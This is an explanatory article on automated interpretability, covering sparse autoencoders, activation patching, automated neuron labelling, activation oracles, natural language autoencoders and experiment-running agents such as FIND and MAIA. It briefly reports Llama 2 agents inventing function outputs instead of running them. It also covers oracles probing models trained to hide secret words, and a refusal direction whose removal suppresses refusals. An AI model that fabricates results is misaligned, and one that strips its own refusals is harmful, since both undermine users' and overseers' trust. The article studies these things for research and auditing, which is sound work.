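# Automated interpretability: AI systems that analyse neural networks and design experiments on them

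## Networks, their internal parts and the experiments run on them

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Developers design a language model's training, but they don't decide what the model learns from it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody records what any of those numbers is for. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards, and for a long time they did this by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected individual neurons and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Language models can now do much of this work. Some read examples of what activates a part of the network, then write a label for that part. Others choose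 an experiment, run it on the network, read the result and choose the next one.

The network under study is called the target model. It is usually a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Following the experiments requires some idea of how a transformer works internally.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers for that token, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another only through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model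 and tens of thousands in a large one.

Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does the following to a token's vector h:

h → h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector equals the embedding plus everything each part added. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single part contributed. The model multiplies the final vector by a matrix U, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token.

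Attn stands for the attention heads. A layer has several of them, running in parallel, and their job is to move information from one token's vector to another's. For every token, a head works out how much weight to give that token and each earlier one:

A = softmax(QᵀK / √s)

Q and K (the "queries" and "keys") are two projections of the stream, and s is their size, often 64 or 128. The head then copies information between positions in proportion to the weights in A. A third projection determines what it copies.

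The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time and moves nothing between tokens:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ turns the vector into a longer list of numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer's version sets negative numbers to zero), and W₂ shortens the list to the stream's size. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the stream carries information for far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one.

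Attention heads and MLP layers are a transformer's components. The number or vector that any part produces for a given input is its activation.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Individual neurons are often poor units to study, though they seem the natural choice, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a well-known vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and researchers disagree about how much of a modern model they make uninterpretable.

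One proposed reason why training produces neurons that react to several unrelated concepts is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A feature here is a direction that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as arrows on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart, with the neurons as the horizontal and vertical axes. However the arrows are rotated together, at least one neuron reacts to all three concepts, even though each concept has its own direction. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other than it has dimensions.

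Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to represent each feature separately. They also list concepts that a single direction describes badly, such as those that lie on a curved surface. The main reason to keep using the hypothesis is that the tool built on it works fairly often.

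That tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary:

z = σ(Eh + b)

The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, where the directions d₁, d₂ and so on stay the same for every input:

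ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises every nonzero weight, so that only a handful of features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. On the token "Paris", the result might be 4.1 times a direction for French cities plus 1.3 times a direction for place names, with thousands of other weights at zero. The SAE could lower the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking all its weights and lengthening all its directions to match, so researchers usually hold each direction at length one. The penalty also shrinks the weights of features that are clearly present, so a popular variant drops it and keeps only the k largest weights, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

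Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a transformer with a single layer. By Anthropic's count, it turned 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Later SAEs on large models have produced millions. Each feature is a direction together with the texts on which it is active, so a person or a machine still has to read those texts and say what they have in common. The features can also be flawed. Some are duplicates, and some have no detectable effect on what the model writes. Sometimes a narrow feature "absorbs" a broader one, so that a feature for animals might not activate on the word "dog" because a dog feature activates instead.

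Features describe what is present in an activation, while a circuit is the subset of a network's parts that together carry out a particular task. A standard example is the induction circuit, which uses two attention heads to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector for C also contains information about B. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B attends to that vector and raises the score of C. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, which is consistent with the circuit's two steps.

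Circuits in larger models are messier. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Experiments that observe

Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over neuroscientists. Anthropic notes that it is possible to record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Some standard experiments only record activity.

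The simplest experiment is to read off an attention pattern, the matrix A above. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). If a head at the last word puts most of its weight on "Mary", that is a clue that the head retrieves the answer.

The logit lens reads the stream partway through the model as though it were already the end:

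p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here h comes from a middle layer and "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. The output is a list of the tokens the model would rank highest if computation stopped at that layer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model given A B C A B might have C among its top 20 candidates at layer 6 but in first place only at the last layer. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output layer takes as input, which may not be true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer.

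A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations at one place in a network. If the probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from those activations.

A vector can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so recovering that information does not show that the model relies on it. Similarly, the head that attends to "Mary" may write its result into a part of the stream that does not affect the answer. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property. Common and rare words differ in their parts of speech, for example, so a classifier that detects frequency can appear to detect grammar. All of these methods yield correlations, which are useful for forming hypotheses. To learn whether the model depends on a part, one has to change that part and see what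 happens. Testing an explanation this way is called causal validation.

### Experiments that intervene

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation a with zero, or with its average over many inputs:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with a overwritten)

M is any score computed from the output, such as the logit of the right answer. If ablating the head that attends to "Mary" makes the logit for "Mary" drop sharply, the head mattered. Replacing an activation with its average is slightly better than replacing it with zero, because zero has no special meaning in the network. Both methods remove everything the component carried. The activations behind "The Colosseum is in" hold many facts at once, including that the sentence is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, so a drop in performance does not show which fact mattered.

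Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, walk through an example. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. Run it again on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one MLP layer's output with the saved version. Then check how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for every layer of interest. In symbols, with a′ for the saved activation:

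effect = M(x) − M(x with a replaced by a′)

M is often the difference between two logits, here "Rome" minus "Paris". If the patch lowers this difference from 5 to 1, its effect is 4. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it can also detect components that make the right answer less likely.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, and they differ only in which landmark they name, so patching between them detects only the parts of the model that depend on the landmark's identity. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence instead locates where the model represents the language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" finds the part that selects which fact to retrieve. A patching result is therefore specific to the prompts used, and a poorly chosen pair can miss most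 of a circuit.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting the Louvre's activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activation was necessary for "Rome". Putting the Colosseum's activation into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two tests can disagree. Suppose a late component works only when two earlier ones both supply the right input. Breaking either one ruins the answer, but repairing only one in a broken run doesn't restore it, because the other is still wrong. If one good input is enough, repairing either one restores the answer, and breaking only one has no visible effect.

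Real models contain backup components. When researchers ablated a "name mover" head in the IOI circuit, which copies the right name to the output, a backup head took over its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. An experimenter who looked only at the change in output after the ablation would credit the original head with about 30% of its real contribution.

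Steering adds a feature's direction to the stream while the model is writing:

h becomes h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it. The direction d can come from an SAE or from subtracting one average activation from another. Researchers have built a "refusal" direction by averaging activations over prompts that a model refuses and subtracting the average over similar prompts that it answers. Adding this direction makes refusals more likely, and removing it makes them less likely. This is evidence that the direction influences refusal, but weaker evidence about what normally causes the model to refuse, since a strong push may disturb several features at once or act through a mechanism that ordinary text never activates. Directions that work on one model or one kind of prompt often fail on another.

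### Three degrees of automation

Software can automate this work to varying degrees. At the low end, an algorithm computes a score. It might patch each connection in the network in turn and discard those whose patching barely changes the output. This locates a circuit but doesn't explain what any of its parts do.

In a single-pass system, people decide in advance what evidence to gather, typically the texts on which a neuron or feature is most active, and a language model reads that evidence and writes a description. If the texts fit two explanations equally well, the model cannot get more evidence.

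An interpretability agent is a language model with tools that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on the target model over several steps. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) and gave it the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. For the IOI task, the agent proposed its own sentences, including one that mentions the same person twice, to test whether a head tracks a name's position or the person's identity. An algorithm would have returned a number for that head, and a single-pass system would have had to guess from the sentences it received.

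The main reason to automate labelling is the number of features. A person labelling one feature per minute would need more than eight years of full-time work to label a million, and dictionaries for large models contain millions. But Barez and colleagues warn that a language model with a systematic error can repeat it in every label it writes, whereas separate human readers would be somewhat more independent of one another.

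There are fewer circuits to analyse, but each takes longer. The published analyses that Haklay and colleagues collected cover circuits of between 8 and 64 attention heads (one circuit also includes four MLP layers), in models that are small by current standards. Each analysis has typically taken several researchers a long time, because every head needs its own round of guesses and targeted prompts. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits its tools had already found in Claude took "a few hours of human effort" for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas the written reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words.

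## Describing neurons, features and activations in a single pass

Single-pass systems differ mainly in their input. Some label a neuron or feature from example texts, while others take the activations themselves and describe what the target model was representing at that moment. For both kinds, most of the difficulty is in checking the description, because a plausible one is fairly easy to produce.

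### Labels from examples

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, devised the labelling procedure that later systems adapted. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. For each neuron there are four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the target model, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the texts where it is highest.
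2. Show these texts to an explainer model, with the activation next to each token, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the explanation to a simulator, a language model that never sees the real activations. It predicts how active the neuron should be on each token if the explanation is right.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation's score.

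With a for the real activations, s for the simulated ones and a bar for an average, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

Take an invented feature for the word "buffer" and the text "a chemical buffer works". The real activations on the four words are 0, 2, 8 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 4, 8 and 0. The averages are 2.5 and 3. The numerator comes to 42 and the two sums under the root to 43 and 44, so

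r = 42 / √(43 × 44) ≈ 0.97

The label gets a nearly perfect score even though the prediction for "chemical" was twice the real value, because correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real values.

Now suppose the feature is also weakly active on the name of the television character Buffy. On "fans of Buffy cheered", the real activations are 0, 0, 3 and 0, but a simulator given the label "something that shields or separates" predicts four zeros. The label omits an entire use of the feature, yet the correlation over all eight words falls only from 0.97 to 0.89, because the strong activations dominate the calculation. If the researchers score only the texts with the highest activations, the "Buffy" text is excluded and the score stays at 0.97.

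The original scores were still low. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the 2023 paper, gives an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that "the vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. It released explanations for all 307,200 neurons anyway, and reported that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Scores rose with larger explainer models. They also rose when GPT-4 went slightly beyond a single pass by proposing possible counterexamples and revising its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

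The difficulty lay partly in the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that were easier to explain, adjusting each one to raise its explanation score. Bau Lab reports that these directions scored 0.718 on average. That figure is somewhat inflated because the search optimised the same score, but it is consistent with the later finding that SAE features are easier to label than neurons.

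In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the same explanations in a different way. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about the concept and on no others, and found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether these carried the concept in the model's computation, and found little or no causal effect.

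### Scoring by sorting texts

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with easier questions. The researchers, most of whom worked at EleutherAI, an open research group, labelled SAE features with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the explainer 40 texts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked.

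In the detection test, a judge model reads the label and five texts in random order, and answers 1 for each text on which it expects the feature to be active and 0 for the others. The test uses 100 texts that activate the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 100 that do not. The score is the share of correct answers. In a related test, called fuzzing, each text has certain tokens marked, and the judge model answers whether these are the ones the label describes.

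| Score | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Check whether the marked tokens fit the label | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Pick out the texts where the feature is active | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Measure the similarity of label and text with a small model | $50 | 0.32 |

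EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The costs are from 2024, and the human ratings cover only 81 features.

The "buffer" example above is modelled on a feature that Paulo and colleagues found. When the explainer saw only the texts with the highest activations, it described something that shields or separates. When it saw texts from the whole range, it added cushions, zones, the word "buff" and Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the broad one 0.93. But showing the whole range doesn't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explainer used the mixed examples to write a vague label about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54. When it saw only the strongest examples, it wrote a sensible label that scored 0.89.

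A random label scores about 0.5, because the feature is active in half the test texts, and the typical label in the study scored about 0.75. A label can pass this balanced test and still be a poor guide to where the feature will be active, because most features are active in fewer than one text in a thousand. A score of 0.74 could mean, for instance, that the judge recognised 50 of the 100 active texts and rejected 98 of the 100 inactive ones. If the feature were active in 100 of 100,000 ordinary texts, a judge using the same label would find 50 of them and wrongly pick out about 2,000 others.

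The inactive texts are also too easy to tell from the active ones, because Paulo and colleagues drew them at random and they rarely contain the same words. A label such as "the word 'bank'" might score well even if the feature responds only to river banks, since few random texts mention banks of any kind. The paper suggests using texts that activate similar features instead, and cites work in which many labels failed to distinguish between such features.

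Different scoring methods can also rate the same label differently. Across 800 labels, the correlation between detection and simulation scores was only 0.44. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the judge could see that the marked word was "is", but 0.43 on detection, because nearly every text contains such a verb. A label for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the simulator to work out which part of the address was active. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, and differences between the scores at least indicate what kind of mistake a label contains.

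Some features are hard to label from the texts that activate them. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no obvious common theme. Paulo and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions of what turning up a feature does to the model's output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A low fuzzing score may mean only that a feature is easier to describe by its effect on the output than by the texts that activate it.

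In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue that free-text labels are often vague and inconsistent from one feature to the next. They replaced these labels with a small structured language, a little like a search pattern. The structured labels were shorter and more consistent, and they helped people predict what a feature would do. They were as accurate as free-text labels but not more so, which suggests that loose wording was not the main source of error.

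A stronger explainer may not remove it either. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored about as well as human labels. The researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama, and both models are now old. Still, if people and two different models score about the same with the same 40 texts, the texts may be limiting the scores.

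### Questions about activations

A label describes a feature in general, but researchers often want to know something more specific, such as what the target model was representing when it wrote a particular word. LatentQA, introduced by Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2024, trains a language model to answer such questions from the target model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to a much wider range of training data.

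An activation oracle begins as a copy of the target model. Its input is a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each of the first three question marks holds the place of one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own vector h at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction keeps only the direction of v, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the result the same length as the oracle's own vector. The oracle then answers in ordinary text. Its input can be one activation or many, including the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt.

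To train it, researchers need activations for which they already know a correct answer. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a hidden instruction. In a conversation where the assistant has been told to act like a pirate, for example, the oracle receives activations and has to describe the assistant's tone.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
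- Prediction of the words just before or after the activations. Any text will do for this, and it made up about 600,000 of the examples.

Training an oracle that reads Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, took 10 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Training one for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on the similar H200.

The most informative tests concern facts that are not in the prompt. In one, the researchers trained target models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave them only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. When asked directly, the target models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly, but it is unclear how much of that knowledge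 was in the activations the oracle received.

In another test, the target models were trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with secret instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. On all four main tests, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method that reads a model's internals, and on three of them they matched or beat the best method of any kind. These results made the oracles an obvious tool for auditors looking for hidden behaviour.

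### Plausible inventions

Oracles aren't trained to say when the activations lack the information they are asked for, so they usually answer anyway. Karvonen and colleagues report that these guesses are often wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles for Qwen3 on new tasks and struggled to get reliable answers. A model judge classed about half of 77 answers as vague or generic. When asked what answer the target model was about to give to arithmetic problems, the oracle repeatedly answered 10 and 12, including for a problem whose answer was −8369.

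An oracle's correct answers can also mislead. Oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby words, so an oracle may recover the text around an activation and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. For example, if the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered only the topic.

They tested for this with pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. The target model's reasoning on both contained the same neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", but the model's internal state should have differed because it lacked information in one case. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

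The oracle's answers can also come from its own training data, which it shares with the target. When asked whether a Chinese model was concealing facts about a censored subject, it could describe those facts without reading them from the model's activations. It sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

The oracle did, however, detect when the researchers steered the target model slightly towards talking like a pirate, before the change was visible in the text. Part of the failure also came from how the oracles were measured. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a task about flattering the user, the original oracle's answers were no better than chance, but its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a case of flattery than for an innocent case 83% of the time.

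Bauer and colleagues also changed the oracle's training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the later part that were hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. The oracle received activations from the earlier part only. This change, together with activations from several layers and a stronger injection, raised the oracle's score on their own tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, though the answers became more specific and contained fewer made-up details.

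Asking the same question repeatedly helps more. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times. The kept answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of the questions produced one. This filter works against random guesses but should help less with an error that the oracle makes every time.

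Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has built related systems that take different approaches. One answers questions about what the target model has inferred about its user. Another first converts the activation into a short list of concepts and then answers from that list, so a reader can check the answer against it.

### Descriptions learned by reconstruction

Anthropic's answer to the shortage of reliable training data was to do without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the error

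‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. The design resembles an SAE with English text in the middle instead of a list of feature weights. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: for each activation, it writes several descriptions, and training makes those with the smallest errors more likely.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early trials, some verbalisers began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor accounts for 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80%.

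An early demonstration used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, and about half the time the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house". This is causal evidence that the description had captured the model's plan, though imperfectly, given the success rate.

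Many of the specific statements in such descriptions are false. For a passage on Korean history, the autoencoder's description included a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A model judge checked each statement in the descriptions against the text the target had read, and found 76 to 93% of them unsupported. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. However, a different judge, which saw only the descriptions, picked the true continuation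 of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

The percentages probably overstate the error somewhat. A correct statement about the target's plans, such as its plan to end the couplet with "rabbit", would count as unsupported because the text doesn't contain it. This doesn't explain the trend as easily. Anthropic's team found that the rate of false statements stayed flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

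False statements can help the reconstructor. A wrong Korean source, for example, still points it towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A description can do that while being wrong about what the activation does, as long as it doesn't fit another activation better. This objection applies to reconstruction as evidence, but not to the rhyme experiment, where the researchers tested the description by intervening.

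Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. They instead had the reconstructor remove noise from a corrupted copy of the activation, a task where knowing "horizontal" helps. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of false statements.

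Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy, using a model judge to reward true statements and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. Accuracy improved substantially, but the descriptions became vague when they applied the reward for longer. They also found that some abilities peaked early. While reconstruction was still improving, for example, descriptions became less informative about how the target solved mathematics problems.

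Their tests give the best evidence that these descriptions can add useful information to what a model gets from the text alone. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a writer's native language, or the period of a book, from descriptions of its own activations than from the passage itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the passage, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either.

Other groups are adapting the method to compare models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how the activations of a model with a secret word differed from those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried. The method takes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so applying it to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

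### Evidence the system cannot request

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature that was labelled in one pass as responding to expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The feature responded to informal French, and the example texts happened to be about technology. An English text on troubleshooting could have exposed the mistake, but the labelling model could not test one. When a system could write its own test texts and revise the label, all its leading candidate labels mentioned French.

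With three language models, a revised label ranked first for 64 to 83% of features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because up to four revised labels competed against one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. The French feature is more persuasive, because it is clear what the original label missed and which test would reveal it.

Systems that read activations have the same limitation. The rabbit description became convincing only after researchers altered the plan and saw the rhyme change, an experiment the verbaliser could not have run itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such readings help predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt. An agent saw a transcript and could make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations, but it could not steer or patch the model. Bazzani and Mossing report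 that activation readers, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better description would not help, and the agent would need to run the edited prompt to find out.

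## Agents that design and run their own experiments

An interpretability agent can run the tests that a single-pass system can't. The agent writes code, a program runs it on the target model and adds the result to the conversation, and the agent decides what to try next. This repeats until the agent writes a final answer or reaches a limit on rounds.

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built an early agent of this kind on GPT-4, along with more than 2,000 artificial problems to test it on. Each problem is a function with a ground truth, because the researchers wrote down what it does before the agent saw it. Some of the functions imitate a neuron. They take a word and return a number for how closely it relates to a hidden concept. A small language model called Vicuna answers 1 (related) or 0 (unrelated), and the function returns

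s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the two answers. When the hidden concept was "road transport", the agent tested these words:

| Round | High or middling output | Output near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
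| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

The agent concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles". This is close, and its method was sensible. It started with unrelated words, noticed the response to "car", guessed that the function was about transport, then compared land, sea and air. But the answer is too broad, since a train is a ground vehicle and scored only 0.13. The agent also never tried a word like "motorway", so it could not tell whether the function responds only to vehicles or to anything connected with roads.

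### What can go wrong at each step

The instructions influence the agent's answer. For these functions, the agent was instructed to look for one or more concepts. These functions did respond to concepts, but many real features respond to a particular spelling or word ending, and an agent with the same prompt might not check for that.

Schwettmann and colleagues noticed that language models tend to begin by testing simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". If the hidden concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*, every output is near zero and the agent has no basis for a hypothesis. Most later agents start instead from the texts or images with the highest activations. This solves the problem but brings back overly narrow labels like "buffer", which missed Buffy because she appeared only in examples with weaker activations.

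A test can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different results. "Road vehicles" and "ground vehicles" both predict a high output for "bus", so testing that word cannot distinguish them, whereas testing "train" can. An agent that tests only inputs for which its favourite hypothesis predicts a high output may settle on a label that passes every test but is far too broad.

Running the experiment is usually the easy part, though weaker models have failed at this too. Agents built on Meta's Llama 2 often made up the function's output instead of calling it. They averaged 1.4 exchanges with the function per problem, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.

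GPT-4 could still misread a good experiment. One numeric function was a smooth step down from 9.7 to 0.7:

f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 · tanh(1.065 · (x − 5.7))

The agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which was enough to locate the drop. The output was 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, so the drop was around 6. The agent reported a drop between −6 and 0, even though its first test had returned 9.7 at 0.

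The last decision is when to stop experimenting. In *FIND*, the agent decided this itself and did not have to look for a counterexample first.

By the researchers' criteria, their best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It wrote working code for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of those that transform text. In an easier test on the text functions, a model judge used the agent's description to pick the right example out of three and succeeded 82% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. The agent often captured the general rule but missed a local exception, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. These results date from 2023, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. The problems remain useful because they show which step failed.

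### MAIA and the single underwater picture

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, took the loop from artificial functions to the neurons of real vision models. Their agent, MAIA, ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It wrote Python programs that could call the following tools:

- a search that returns the 15 images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, on which the neuron is most active, with the active region highlighted
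- an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and an editor that changes one thing in a picture
- a fresh copy of GPT-4V that describes the highlighted regions without having seen MAIA's hypotheses
- a log of earlier results

MAIA could use the image generator to make pictures of a pet and a child wearing bow ties, to check whether a neuron responds to bow ties wherever they appear.

A dog-classification task shows how the tools work together. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise four breeds from pictures in which each breed usually had the same kind of background. Some neurons could therefore depend on the background, such as a beach or snow, instead of the dog. MAIA looked at the images that most activated a neuron and, if they shared a background, often generated all four breeds in different settings and compared the activations. It labelled a neuron "selective" if it stayed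 active for one breed in every setting, and "spurious" if it was active for several breeds or only with certain backgrounds.

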